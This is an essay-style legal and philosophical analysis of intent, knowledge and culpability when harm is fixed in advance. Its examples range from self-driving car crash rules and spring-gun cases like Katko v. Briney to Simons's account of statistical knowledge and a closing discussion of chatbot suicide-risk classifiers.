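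One can apply the distinction to a rule by asking whether the rule would have done its job if the victim had not been there. A rule that sends a car into the next lane to avoid a pile-up still works if that lane is empty, so any collision there is a side effect. But if the car's brakes have failed on a hill and the rule steers it into an occupied van because the van is heavy enough to stop it, the collision is a means of stopping the car, since the rule would fail without the van.

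Even then, the developer could say that she needed the van's mass and did not need its passengers to be injured. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because describing an intention narrowly enough can turn almost any harm into a side effect. A man who shoots a burglar in the leg could say that he only wanted the burglar to stop walking. Most people would reject that excuse, since shooting someone in the leg is injuring him. The van is a harder case, because its passengers might well walk away unhurt.

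Lin argues that choosing what to collide with "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". He imagines a car programmed to hit a Volvo rather than a less crashworthy vehicle, so that the owners of safe cars systematically bear the burden of other people's accidents. Such a car does select what to hit, as a missile does. But a missile fails if its target escapes, whereas the carmaker would be pleased if the Volvo avoided the collision.

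This does not make the Volvo rule acceptable. Lin also describes a car that protects its own occupants by hitting the lightest object available, so it hits an eight-year-old girl rather than an 80-year-old woman. The girl's injuries are a side effect by the test above, but a developer who chose that rule would still have done something appalling, because choosing a rule can show gross indifference to a person without intending to harm her.

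### Two motorcyclists

In Lin's best-known example, a car about to crash can swerve into either of two motorcyclists in adjacent lanes, one wearing a helmet and one not. The car's occupants are about equally safe either way, but the rider without a helmet would probably die. It therefore seems reasonable to program the car to hit the rider with the helmet. Lin objects that this penalizes riders for being responsible and might encourage some of them to stop wearing helmets.

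Invented numbers help separate the two complaints. Suppose the collision kills an unhelmeted rider 80 percent of the time and a helmeted one 10 percent of the time, and that such choices come up ten times a year among a million riders. Always hitting the helmeted rider saves about seven lives a year. If riding without a helmet adds one in 2,000 to a person's yearly risk of death, the rule does more harm than good if it leads more than about 14,000 riders to give up their helmets. But giving up a helmet for this reason would be foolish, since the rule adds only about one in a million to a rider's yearly risk. Lin's worry about incentives is therefore probably weak, at least while such choices are rare. His worry about fairness doesn't depend on these numbers.

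The rule's author does not intend to harm the helmeted rider, according to the test of means and side effects. The car swerves to avoid the crash ahead, and an empty lane would have been better. The rider can fairly complain that the car hit him because of his helmet, but that complaint is about how the rule distributes harm.

A rule may instead name a class of victims, such as "hit a motorcycle rather than a car". The developer doesn't know which motorcyclist the car will hit, but that is no defense to a charge of intending harm, because a person who plants a bomb in a crowded station intends to kill whoever is there. Whether the harm is her purpose depends on why she wrote the rule. It is her purpose if she hated motorcyclists and wanted fewer of them on the road, but not if she wanted to protect her customers from heavier vehicles. Since either motive could produce the same line of code,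 a prosecutor would have to look for evidence of her intention in emails and meeting notes.

A rule to minimize total injury does not name a victim, but with the numbers above, it makes the car hit the helmeted rider every time. A ban on naming victims would therefore change the software's wording but not its behavior. It is hard to describe such a rule as aiming at injury when its whole purpose is to reduce injury. The main objection is that it treats the rider's safety as something to trade for a stranger's.

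A developer can avoid choosing between the riders by programming the car only to brake, so that it hits whatever is in front of it. Lin points out that hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a tailgater behind. In the 1970s, the German jurist Harro Otto described a case that raises the same problem for a human driver. A careless pedestrian steps into the road, and the driver can save him by braking, but a motorcyclist following too closely will then hit the back of the car and die. A developer who programs the car to brake regardless hasn't aimed at the motorcyclist. She has still decided in advance, as she would with any other rule, that people's positions on the road will determine who is hurt, though that may well be a sensible decision.

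The last variation is a random choice. In the motorcyclists case, it would raise the expected number of deaths per collision from 0.1 to 0.45. Randomness removes bias, but it doesn't remove intention either, since a man who tosses a coin to decide which of two people to shoot intends to kill the loser. Coca-Vila (2017), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, recommends a lottery for Otto's case, where he thinks the two victims have equal claims. A lottery treats them as equals, keeps out racist or sexist preferences, and prevents anyone from manipulating the result. Lin finds it troubling to leave a life to chance when there may be reasons, however distasteful, for choosing one person over another.

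### Spring guns

Property owners were setting up harm in advance long before software existed. A spring gun is a loaded gun with a wire attached to its trigger, so that it fires at whoever disturbs the wire. It follows the rule "if someone opens this door, shoot them". By the test above, the shot is a means, because the device has failed if the burglar comes in and the bullet misses.

English courts at first cared mostly about warnings. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not recover damages after he stepped on a wire. The decision caused such a protest that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns with intent to cause grievous injury, except in a house at night. In *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), the owner of a walled garden had run wires across the paths to a gun after thieves took flowers and roots worth £20. A young man who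 climbed in to fetch a stray peafowl set it off. There was no warning notice, and the Court of Common Pleas held the owner liable. Justice Burrough pointed out that if the owner had been there, he would have had no right even to detain the young man, and reasoned that a person may not use a device to do what the law forbids him to do himself.

Iowa's highest court applied this principle in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). After ten years of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height and then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. When Marvin Katko opened the door, looking for old bottles and fruit jars, the gun fired and he lost much of the bone and flesh of his lower right leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

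The court affirmed the award, holding that owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure merely to protect property, and may not arrange for a machine to use it in their absence. (It did not decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the point in time.)

Briney testified that he "did not intend to injure anyone", and Justice Larson dissented because he thought the jury had never properly decided whether this was true. The Brineys claimed they had wanted only to frighten intruders. Larson would have held them liable for negligence at most unless they had intended to kill or seriously injure. The majority noted that Briney could not explain why he had used a loaded shell and aimed it where a person would be. It seems right to test a developer's denial the same way, by looking at what the device would have to do to succeed.

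Iowa has since made setting such devices a crime without requiring intent to injure. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) prohibits setting a spring gun, or a trap that could seriously injure a person and that the setter intends a person to spring, even if nobody sets it off.

*People v. Ceballos* (1974), from the Supreme Court of California, is the most informative case on judgment at the moment of harm. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo. Somebody stole his tools, and two months later he found pry marks on the garage door. He mounted a .22 caliber pistol inside and wired it to the door. Two days after that, while he was out, an unarmed 16-year-old named Stephen pulled the door open and the gun shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

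Ceballos argued that he would have been entitled to shoot a burglar if he had been at home, so he was entitled to have the gun do it. Several American courts had accepted this reasoning. The California court rejected it for criminal cases because an owner could not know who would open the door, so his guilt would depend on luck. It added that Ceballos would have failed even under that rule, as nobody was at home for the burglars to threaten.

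The court objected that such devices are "without mercy or discretion". A person who is present may see that the intruder is a boy, or a firefighter, and hold fire. An owner who sets a trap gives up that chance, whoever comes through the door, and in the court's view this makes his position worse than if he had waited inside with a gun. On Lin's argument, the programmer is culpable for having had so much time to think beforehand. Ceballos had also thought beforehand, but the court faulted him because nobody would be exercising judgment when the gun fired.

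How much of this applies to a car depends on what the car can detect. A pistol wired to a door responds to one fact, whereas a car can respond to thousands, and a developer can require it to brake for anything resembling a person. The objection that a machine lacks discretion weakens as the machine gets better at telling cases apart. Burrough's principle, though, applies however good the sensors are. An owner who could not lawfully shoot a burglar could not lawfully have a machine do it, even one that recognized burglars perfectly. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, raises *Katko* in connection with security robots, and an armed guard robot would be a much closer parallel to that case than a car.

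The analogy between spring guns and cars fails mainly because their purposes differ. The tort rule in *Katko* concerns devices whose only purpose is to kill or injure, whereas a car exists to transport people. The owner of a spring gun also creates a danger where there was none, while a crash rule applies when somebody is likely to be hurt whatever the car does. The comparison is worse for the developer in one respect, because Katko and Stephen had broken in, whereas a motorcyclist in the next lane has every right to be there and carmakers can't warn him away with a notice.

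The parallel is mostly weak for chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice isn't aimed at anybody, and the user can check the advice before following it. But a developer could build a real trap, for example by making its chatbot answer requests for explosives with instructions altered to injure whoever followed them. The injury would be the means of stopping the bomb-maker, and a curious teenager who asked would get the same instructions. Refusing the request, like putting a better lock on the garage, would deny access without injuring anyone.

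### Claiming necessity in advance

If some crash rules do involve a conditional intent to harm, they may still be justified. The law of necessity sometimes permits a person to cause a harm to prevent a greater one. The Model Penal Code's version requires that the person believe the act is necessary, and that the harm avoided be greater than the harm the broken law is meant to prevent. Its drafters thought that this could cover killing, and gave the example of someone who breaches a dike and floods a farm because nothing else will save a town. English judges, by contrast, had refused the defense in *R v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884) to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy.

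The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, applies Anglo-American necessity law to the programming of cars. He considers, among other principles, the ban on intentional killing outside self-defense. If that ban holds, it matters a great deal whether a collision is a means of saving others or a side effect, because a developer who planned a death as a means could not justify it by the number of lives saved.

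Necessity is normally a defense for somebody who faces a danger now, which a developer at her desk does not. In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court considered whether necessity could justify rules set in advance, in a case about interrogators who used physical force on suspects to find out about planned bombings. The court accepted that an individual interrogator might plead necessity at his own trial, but it refused to let the security service base standing instructions on that defense. It reasoned that necessity concerns a person improvising in response to an event, and that only the legislature could grant a general power to use force.

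A crash rule is a standing instruction too. The parallel isn't exact, since carmakers are private companies and don't need a grant of power to build a product. But it suggests that a developer who wants to cause harm in a class of future cases should look for a statute that permits it. Legislatures do grant such permissions, as in traffic codes that let fire engines go through red lights without requiring each driver to argue necessity afterwards.

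A court must also decide when to assess the justification. If it assesses it as of the moment of the crash, the developer's guilt depends on which crashes happen to occur, and the California court refused to let criminal guilt depend on that kind of luck. At the moment of programming, however, there is no imminent danger. The best solution is probably to ask whether the rule, judged on what its author knew, prescribes lawful conduct across the situations in which it will apply.

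### Coca-Vila's account

Coca-Vila, a criminal lawyer, asks what a self-driving car may lawfully do in a dilemma, and leaves aside how to punish a programmer whose car does something else. He thinks no one can plead instinct or a lack of blame for a rule written in advance, with time to deliberate. Writing the rule in advance also makes some solutions easier to defend, since the programmer doesn't know whom the rule will harm or whether the situation will ever arise.

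Coca-Vila rejects the principle of the lesser evil because, in his view, it pools everybody's interests as if society were a single person. Under his principle of autonomy, people must bear their own misfortunes and may not pass them on to someone uninvolved. A principle of solidarity makes a limited exception, requiring people to put up with minor harm when that protects someone else's much weightier interest. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code fits this pattern because it requires the interests to be weighed and the protected one to "substantially" outweigh the other. One life never substantially outweighs another, and Coca-Vila does not allow lives to be added up.

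His conclusions are sometimes startling:

- A car whose brakes have failed may not mount the sidewalk and kill a pedestrian to save its passenger.
- If ten young adults run recklessly into the road, the car may not swerve and kill an elderly cyclist to save them. It must steer toward the ten, because they carelessly caused the danger.
- If a passenger's only hope is an emergency braking lane in which two children are playing, the car should enter it and kill them. The lane is there for that purpose, so he regards the children as the people already in danger.
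- The car should hit the motorcyclist with the helmet if he will suffer only slight injuries. If he would break a bone, the car must hit the one without a helmet, who will die.

The last result is hard to accept. Under a rule that lets a man die to spare a stranger a broken arm, people owe each other very little solidarity, even if the man should have worn a helmet. The rule also requires the car to predict fractures, which no developer could guarantee.

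Another of Coca-Vila's examples closely resembles Lin's junction. A driver is parking an SUV when he sees a runaway truck coming toward him and two children playing behind him. He drives off, and the truck kills the children, although a collision with the SUV would have killed nobody. Coca-Vila holds that the driver has merely moved his own car, as anyone may, and has not passed his misfortune on to the children, because they had no right to use him as a shield.

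On this view, the engineer's dodging rule is lawful, and it makes no difference that he planned it. But his principle of solidarity may count against the rule. The SUV driver would have been seriously injured if he had stayed, whereas the people in Lin's car faced only a dented bumper and whiplash. Two children's lives substantially outweigh those harms. If the car could detect the children, there is a decent argument that its makers should have programmed it to stay where it was.

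Coca-Vila thinks that planning can make a harm more legitimate, which is the reverse of Lin's intuition about advance instructions. He gives the example of a railway signalman who follows an established contingency plan and diverts a train to prevent a head-on collision, killing a passenger who has wandered onto the side track. Because the plan already existed, the signalman is doing what everyone could expect and hasn't picked a victim. But an existing plan can't be enough, because a carmaker could then make any group the expected victims by publishing a plan to hit them. The plan itself needs a justification, and the signalman's has one because keeping trains apart protects everybody who uses the railway.

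### The German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing down such rules. In 2017, its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said that software should accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. For unavoidable accidents, the commission prohibited weighing victims against one another and any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved in creating them.

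The ban on trading victims is hard to reconcile with the commission's view that general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable. One way to do so is to assess the risks before anybody knows who will be in which crash. A rule that lowers everyone's risk sacrifices nobody at that stage, even if it later leads a car to hit one person instead of two. This defense doesn't work for every rule. A motorcyclist who always wears a helmet already knows that a rule favoring collisions with helmeted riders can only raise his risk.

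Germany passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) credits the act with giving Germany the worldwide lead in regulating such cars, but he writes of its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. As passed, the act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

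The act settles Lin's case of the girl and the grandmother, since the car may not consider their ages. It doesn't settle whether a car may kill one person to save five. A helmet is arguably equipment and not a personal characteristic, so the act seems to leave the choice between the helmeted and unhelmeted motorcyclists to the developer as well.

Constitutional law can also limit legislation that chooses in advance who is harmed. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked planes that terrorists meant to use as weapons. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects. A law telling cars to kill bystanders whenever doing so would save more lives would presumably meet the same objection, although a general rule for reducing risk differs considerably from an order to shoot down a particular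 plane.

### Keeping a duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering who worked on the problem with Ford, thinks developers should not rank victims. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that traffic law already contains the answer. Every driver owes other road users a duty of care and may break the traffic code only when necessary to avoid a collision. A car may cross a double yellow line to get around a bicycle, but not when there is oncoming traffic, because that would breach the duty of care to the people in the other lane.

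A car that always kept this duty would collide with somebody only if that person had breached a duty to it, or if an event such as a mechanical failure or a falling tree intervened. When another person causes the conflict, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them "without dragging anybody else into it". The software never compares one person's likely injuries with another's. Gerdes says this amounts to a few rules that engineers can write, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a prudent speed.

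Gerdes and Coca-Vila reach similar results for the ten young adults and the cyclist, but Gerdes's rule is easier to describe without referring to an intention to harm. His car brakes for the young people until the moment of impact. The motorcyclists' dilemma also wouldn't ordinarily arise, since a car that keeps its distance can usually stop behind a motorcycle. If it couldn't stop in time, it would brake in its lane rather than hit the other rider, whether or not that rider wore a helmet.

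The approach does determine who bears the remaining risk, though. Often that will be the person who made the mistake, who will sometimes be a small child. When nobody is at fault, as when a sinkhole opens in front of the car, the duty of care gives less guidance because the car may owe the same duty to everyone it could hit. Gerdes makes a similar point about responsibility-sensitive safety, an industry approach that keeps certain distances around the car. It doesn't explicitly deal with unavoidable collisions, but the car will still do something when one happens.

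Gerdes said in January 2023 that manufacturers had generally rejected the utilitarian solution and would say that they were programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became the robotaxi company Waymo, told *The Guardian* in 2016 that the answer was almost always to slam on the brakes. Both descriptions are general and some years old, and neither establishes how a robotaxi on the road in 2026 behaves when braking is not enough.

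A company that really programs its cars only for safety and braking has a good answer to the charge that it intends harm, but it still has to decide how much its cars should be able to detect. In Lin's junction crash, the truck driver caused the conflict, and Gerdes's principle would let the car move out of the way only if it could do so without putting others at risk. Whether the car should have stayed put therefore depends on whether it could have detected the children behind it and whether its makers should have given it that ability.

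## Knowing that someone will be harmed without knowing who

A carmaker can program its cars to do nothing more harmful than brake and still be almost certain that some of them will kill people. It doesn't want these deaths and has written no rule that selects a victim. But under the Model Penal Code, people cause harm knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it, even if they don't want it to, and a knowing killing is murder, just like a purposeful one. Read literally, the Code puts any sufficiently large maker of cars, ladders or vaccines in the same category as the getaway driver who runs down a pedestrian.

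Hardly anyone accepts that result, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. The law professor Kenneth Simons makes the most sustained attempt in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualized knowledge, which is knowing that one's act will harm a particular person, from statistical knowledge, which is knowing that an activity will almost certainly harm someone, but not whom. In his view, a person who goes ahead with only statistical knowledge is ordinarily much less culpable, and often not culpable at all.

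### A driver, two tunnels and a trapped worker

Simons argues using examples about four people: Clara, who speeds; Agatha and Bertha, who build tunnels; and Eleanor, who must decide what to do about a trapped worker. The details and figures below are illustrative.

Clara drives home too fast because she likes to. She knows that each trip has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone. If she made the trip 500,000 times, which would take almost 700 years at two trips a day, she would almost certainly kill someone. But each trip, including tonight's, is careless or perhaps reckless, not a knowing killing.

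Agatha's company is digging a very long tunnel. From earlier projects she can predict that about six workers will die, even if she takes every reasonable precaution. Bertha uses the same crews, methods and precautions on a tunnel a hundredth as long, so the chance that anyone dies is about 6 percent. Agatha is practically certain that someone will die on her project, while Bertha can reasonably expect no deaths on hers. Yet each worker runs the same risk per shift on both projects, and it is hard to see what Agatha has done wrong that Bertha hasn't.

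Eleanor learns that a worker is trapped in a section her crew is about to fill with concrete. Stopping would be very expensive, so she tells them to carry on, and the man dies. She did not want to kill him and would have been delighted if he had escaped. Nearly everyone would still call this murder or something close to it, even though she foresaw one death and Agatha foresaw six.

If the number of expected deaths or the certainty of a death determined culpability, Agatha would be at least as bad as Eleanor. Simons needs to explain both why Agatha is no worse than Bertha and why Eleanor is much worse than either.

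### Adding up risks

Simons uses two principles of invariance to compare Agatha with Bertha. Both rest on the idea that adding up the risks a person has imposed does not change that person's culpability, whether one project exposes many people or one person takes the same small risk many times. If it was reasonable to expose each worker to the dangers of tunnelling, it was reasonable to expose all of them, even though the total makes a death nearly certain. If each of Clara's trips was reckless, she has been reckless many times, but she never became a knowing killer.

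This is compatible with Ferzan's view that the number of culpable choices matters. Clara has more to answer for after a thousand trips than after one, and a court might reasonably punish her more, but the kind of fault is the same. If a single exposure was not culpable, repeating it adds no culpability.

Eleanor's case needs a different principle, which Simons calls special stringency. Under this principle, someone who knows that an act will seriously harm a particular person needs a far stronger justification than someone who spreads a small risk over many people. Suppose Agatha could prevent one of her six expected deaths by spending $200 million on a different ventilation system. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at around $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so few people would blame her for declining. But Eleanor could not defend herself by showing that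 the rescue would have cost $200 million.

Simons's principle belongs to a family of moral views in which each person has a claim against being sacrificed, and other people's savings can't simply outweigh that claim. A strict utilitarian, by contrast, would count each death equally and say that Eleanor and Agatha should spend the same amount to prevent one. Each of Agatha's workers faces a small risk, for which the company pays wages and provides protection, whereas the trapped man faces near-certain death, and nothing he could have accepted beforehand seems to make that fair to him.

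The contrast between certain and uncertain harm to one person is also less sharp than the legal categories suggest. If Eleanor thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the man was in there, she wouldn't know that pouring the concrete would kill him, and the Code would classify her as reckless. Her choice would still be appalling for much the same reason, which is that a large share of the danger falls on one man whose situation she is aware of.

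### The Restatement's limit on certainty

American tort law faces the same difficulty. It counts a harm as intentional if the defendant either wanted it or knew that it was substantially certain to follow. In a comment on its definition of intent, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, gives examples of why the second half of this test needs a limit. The owner of a planned high-rise can confidently predict that construction workers will be seriously injured. A railroad can be sure that its trains will hurt people over the years, and a knife manufacturer knows that some customers will cut themselves. The *Restatement* denies that any of them causes these injuries intentionally. It would limit this half of the test to defendants who know that they will harm a particular victim, or someone within a small class of potential victims in a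 localized area.

Simons relies on this comment as evidence that the law already draws his distinction, even though the standard definitions of knowledge don't mention it. A federal court in Maryland had drawn it a few years earlier in *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1997). A truck driver who developed lung cancer after years of sharing a cab with a smoker sued the cigarette manufacturer for battery, which is an intentional tort. The court accepted that the company might have known that smoke would reach some nonsmokers, but held that this was not enough because the company was not substantially certain that smoke would reach any particular nonsmoker.

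The comment's second category, the small class in a localized area, is needed for cases such as that of a demolition contractor who knows that one of four squatters is still inside a building but not which one. It would be absurd for him to escape a finding of knowledge because he couldn't name the squatter. But the category has no clear upper limit. A factory with 2,000 workers is localized, and it is unclear whether 2,000 people are a small class.

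### A fleet that drives a billion miles

Suppose a company's self-driving cars cause 5 deaths per billion miles. A 10-mile trip then carries a one in 20 million risk of a death. No one would say that an engineer who approved that trip knew it would kill someone.

Now suppose the fleet makes 100 million such trips, covering a billion miles. The expected number of deaths is 5. If the deaths occur independently, the chance of none is e^(−5), or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 99.3 percent. Only the number of trips has changed, but the company's executives are now practically certain that their cars will kill somebody.

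It is hard to believe that scale alone made anyone more culpable. Suppose ten separate companies each drive 100 million miles with the same cars. Each expects half a death and has about a 39 percent chance of causing at least one, so none of them has knowledge in the Code's sense. If the ten companies merge, the new company does have it. Under a literal reading of the Code, ten companies that were innocent or at worst reckless would become one that kills knowingly, even though the cars drive the same way and pedestrians are in no more danger.

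That reading would also give companies a strange incentive to limit how much their fleets drive. The recent death rate on American roads is roughly 12 per billion miles. If the fleet replaced human drivers with that record, it would save about seven lives per billion miles, but its executives would count as "knowing" killers once it drove enough for the benefits to be large.

Scale does change two things that matter to culpability, though. A large fleet generates more evidence. A company whose cars have driven 10 million miles expects 0.05 deaths and can't learn much about its fatality rate from its own record. After several billion miles it knows the rate fairly well, and it may also know that a particular junction layout or lighting condition accounts for many of the deaths. If it then leaves the cars unchanged, it makes a further choice, of the kind Ferzan counts separately.

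Scale also makes precautions cheaper per person protected. Suppose that a $20 million software project would reduce deaths from 5 per billion miles to 4, and value each prevented death at $13 million. For a company whose cars will drive 10 million miles, the expected benefit is $130,000, so skipping the project is easy to defend. If the cars will drive 10 billion miles, the expected benefit is $130 million, and skipping the project looks negligent or worse. This doesn't contradict the invariance principles, which concern adding together risks of the same quality. At the larger scale, each trip is less justifiable because making it safer costs less.

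### Objections

One objection to giving statistical victims less weight is that they are real people. Someone will be harmed, and it is no comfort to them that the company couldn't have named them in advance. Psychologists have found that people give more to help one identified victim than to help many anonymous ones, which suggests that a preference for known victims may be a bias rather than a moral insight.

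On Simons's principles, the company is less culpable because of each person's position when the decision is made, not because the victims are anonymous. Each of Agatha's workers has a small chance of dying and a share in the benefits, so she can justify the project to each of them. Eleanor has nothing comparable to offer the man trapped in the concrete. Agatha's workers still matter exactly as much as he does, and she owes every one of them reasonable precautions.

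This reply is reasonably good, but it seems that someone could evade it by drawing lots, which would turn any sacrifice into a small risk for everyone. The philosopher Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, considers researchers who select children at random for lethal experiments that will save a much larger number. Before the selection, each child's risk is tiny, as it is in a vaccination program that will kill a few unpredictable recipients. Frick breaks the process into stages and requires a justification at each one. The vaccination program passes because a doctor doesn't have to do anything at any stage that she can't justify to the child in front of her. The experiment fails once the lots have been drawn, because the researchers must then knowingly kill a particular child. By the same test, a company entitled to launch a product on statistical knowledge must justify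 itself again if it later learns who is in danger.

Some critics object that large firms choose their scale and profit from it. Agatha chose a project that would certainly kill, while Bertha passed up the chance to bid for it. But expanding also multiplies the benefits, and as many workers would have died if many small builders had dug the same long tunnel in sections. The objection applies better to firms that expand faster than they can make their products safe. They are at fault for the extra risk on each trip, as a small firm would be too. There may also be good reasons to make a large firm pay for all the deaths it causes, but a duty to compensate can be based on its profits or its ability to insure, even if it is not guilty of anything.

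The third objection is that some statistical risks are so unjustifiable that imposing them is as bad as knowingly killing. A company might leave out a part to save two dollars a car, expecting 100 people to die in fires as a result. Simons allows for this, since his claim is only about ordinary cases and excludes extremely unjustifiable risks. The company is condemned because two dollars would be a contemptible reason for creating that danger even in a single car, not because the risks add up across all the cars.

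Purpose is a separate exception. Somebody who puts cyanide in one bottle of painkillers on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, and each customer's risk may be small. But he wants someone to die, and he couldn't justify any part of what he did to any customer. The invariance principles don't protect him, because they apply only to people whose individual exposures were defensible.

### Going ahead after a cost-benefit analysis

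If statistical knowledge is not ordinarily culpable, then acquiring it isn't culpable either. A company might estimate how many deaths its product will cause, compare them with the benefits and the cost of precautions, and then release the product. This leaves a record that it knew people would die. Simons concludes that going ahead after such an analysis is not by itself evidence of guilt, although juries have sometimes punished companies for it. Agatha is no more culpable if she writes "six deaths" in a spreadsheet than if she relies on a vague sense that tunnels are dangerous. She is arguably less culpable, because only the spreadsheet lets her compare precautions.

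The contents of the analysis can still be damning. A company that counts expected settlements as the only cost of killing people has left out the main thing it should have considered. So has one that counts its customers' deaths but ignores those of pedestrians. The kind of analysis that Agatha might reasonably use is also no defense for Eleanor, because special stringency means that the expense of stopping work can't justify burying a man alive. A developer's culpability depends on the quality of its reasons and the size and distribution of the risk, and the analysis is useful as evidence of those.

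Simons's position here is a serious problem for the idea that deliberation increases culpability. A developer who calculates carefully will often have the most precise statistical knowledge. If precision raised culpability, a developer who launched without estimating the number of victims would be the least culpable.

### How ordinary people sort mental states

Simons and the Restatement describe how courts should treat knowledge. Jurors may treat it differently, and several experiments have tested whether they distinguish knowledge from intent and from recklessness.

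Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012), in *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, asked participants to assign civil or criminal liability to an employer who had harmed an employee. They varied the employer's state of mind and the kind of knowledge the employer had. This matters in practice because injured American workers usually receive insurance payments and can't sue their employers over accidents, but many states make an exception for intentional wrongs. In New Jersey, for example, an employer kept the safety guard on a rolling mill tied back for years and lowered it only for government inspections. The state's supreme court held in *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery Co.* (2002) that a jury could find the employer was substantially certain that somebody would be hurt.

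Participants treated an employer who knowingly caused harm as having caused it intentionally, as the law does. They went further than the law by assigning the same liability to an employer who had merely put the employee at risk as to one who had harmed the employee on purpose, even when the employer knew of only a low risk. But when Mueller and colleagues asked them directly what best described the risk-taking employer's state of mind, participants did not choose intention. They could distinguish the mental states but mostly ignored the distinction when they assigned liability. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which people who already think someone should be held liable make whatever finding allows it.

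They also tested three kinds of missing knowledge:

| What the employer did not know | Effect on participants' judgments |
|---|---|
| Who would be hurt | None |
| When the person would be hurt | Fewer judgments that the harm was intentional |
| How the injury would happen | Few judgments of intention, and significantly smaller consequences across various remedies |

The top row seems to count against Simons's view, since not knowing who would be hurt is part of his definition of statistical knowledge. However, an employer's workforce may well be the kind of small, localized group that the Restatement's comment treats like a particular victim. The experiment doesn't show that people would judge a carmaker with millions of potential victims the same way. The other two rows favor most developers, who rarely know when or how a death will happen. They favor a developer less once it has recorded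 the same failure in a dozen incident reports, because by then it knows fairly precisely how the next person will be hurt.

Participants thought the employer should pay the injured worker's medical expenses regardless of what a wrongdoer knew. This fits the distinction between culpability and liability rather well.

The important distinction for developers who foresee harm but don't want it is between knowledge and recklessness, and people draw it less reliably than others. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) wrote 30 stories about people who caused harm, each in five versions in which the main character was purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent or blameless. Participants regularly distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the Code's definitions, but they could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. In a homicide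 case, that distinction can determine whether the crime is murder or manslaughter.

This only partly conflicts with the employer study. Mueller and colleagues wrote each case to be a clear example of one mental state and avoided borderline cases. A lawsuit over a design-time choice is likely to be borderline, with a developer that was aware of a risk, had a rough estimate of it, and whose staff disagreed about what the estimate meant.

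How bad the outcome is can also affect what people think the defendant had in mind. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a profitable program will harm the environment, says he doesn't care about that, and approves it. Of these people, 82 percent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Among those who read a version in which the program would help the environment, only 23 percent said that he helped it intentionally. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) connects these findings with research on severity, which found that observers infer more carelessness when the harm is worse. Observers also impose stiffer penalties for severe harms even after researchers control for perceived negligence.

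Knobe's chairman is certain that harm will follow and says he doesn't care, so he is closer to Eleanor than to Agatha. People might judge a developer less harshly if it foresaw a few deaths and spent heavily to prevent them. But a jury judges the developer only after a death, when it knows who the victim is, and the company's statistical knowledge can then easily look like knowledge about that person.

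### When a user's account is flagged

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to over a million people. Any company with that many users can be practically certain that some users in crisis will receive a bad answer, and it may suspect that a few of them will die as a result.

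This is statistical knowledge, and on Simons's view it doesn't by itself make the release culpable. Whether it was culpable depends on what the company did to prevent bad answers, how much good the chatbot does for other users (including others in crisis) and how burdensome further precautions would have been. The chatbot's maker is easier to defend than Agatha in one respect, because most of these users were in danger before they opened the app. But Agatha's workers know that tunnels are dangerous, while a distressed teenager may have no idea that a long conversation can weaken a chatbot's safeguards, and this makes the maker harder to defend.

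Most such companies also run classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of danger and flag some accounts. A flag links the risk to one person, but it doesn't necessarily give the company individualized knowledge. Suppose that 0.15 percent of users are in crisis, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 1,350 people in crisis and 9,985 who are not. Only about 12 percent of the flagged users are in crisis, and far fewer will come to serious harm.

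The test for whether the company "knows" something about a flagged user depends on whether that something is a result of the company's act or a fact. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) note that jurors may have to decide what a defendant was thinking about either one, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs, and that very little research had investigated how people do this. The Model Penal Code requires practical certainty only for results. A person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

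A user's being suicidal is a fact, while the user's death would be a result, and a 12 percent flag establishes neither. If a safety employee then reads the conversation and finds a plan, a method and a date, she is aware of a high probability that the user is suicidal. But the user's death is still far from practically certain, because most people survive a suicidal crisis. So if she closes the file and does nothing, she probably still lacks the knowledge required for a knowing homicide. She is more like Eleanor when Eleanor thinks there is an even chance that the man is trapped, and the natural charge is recklessness.

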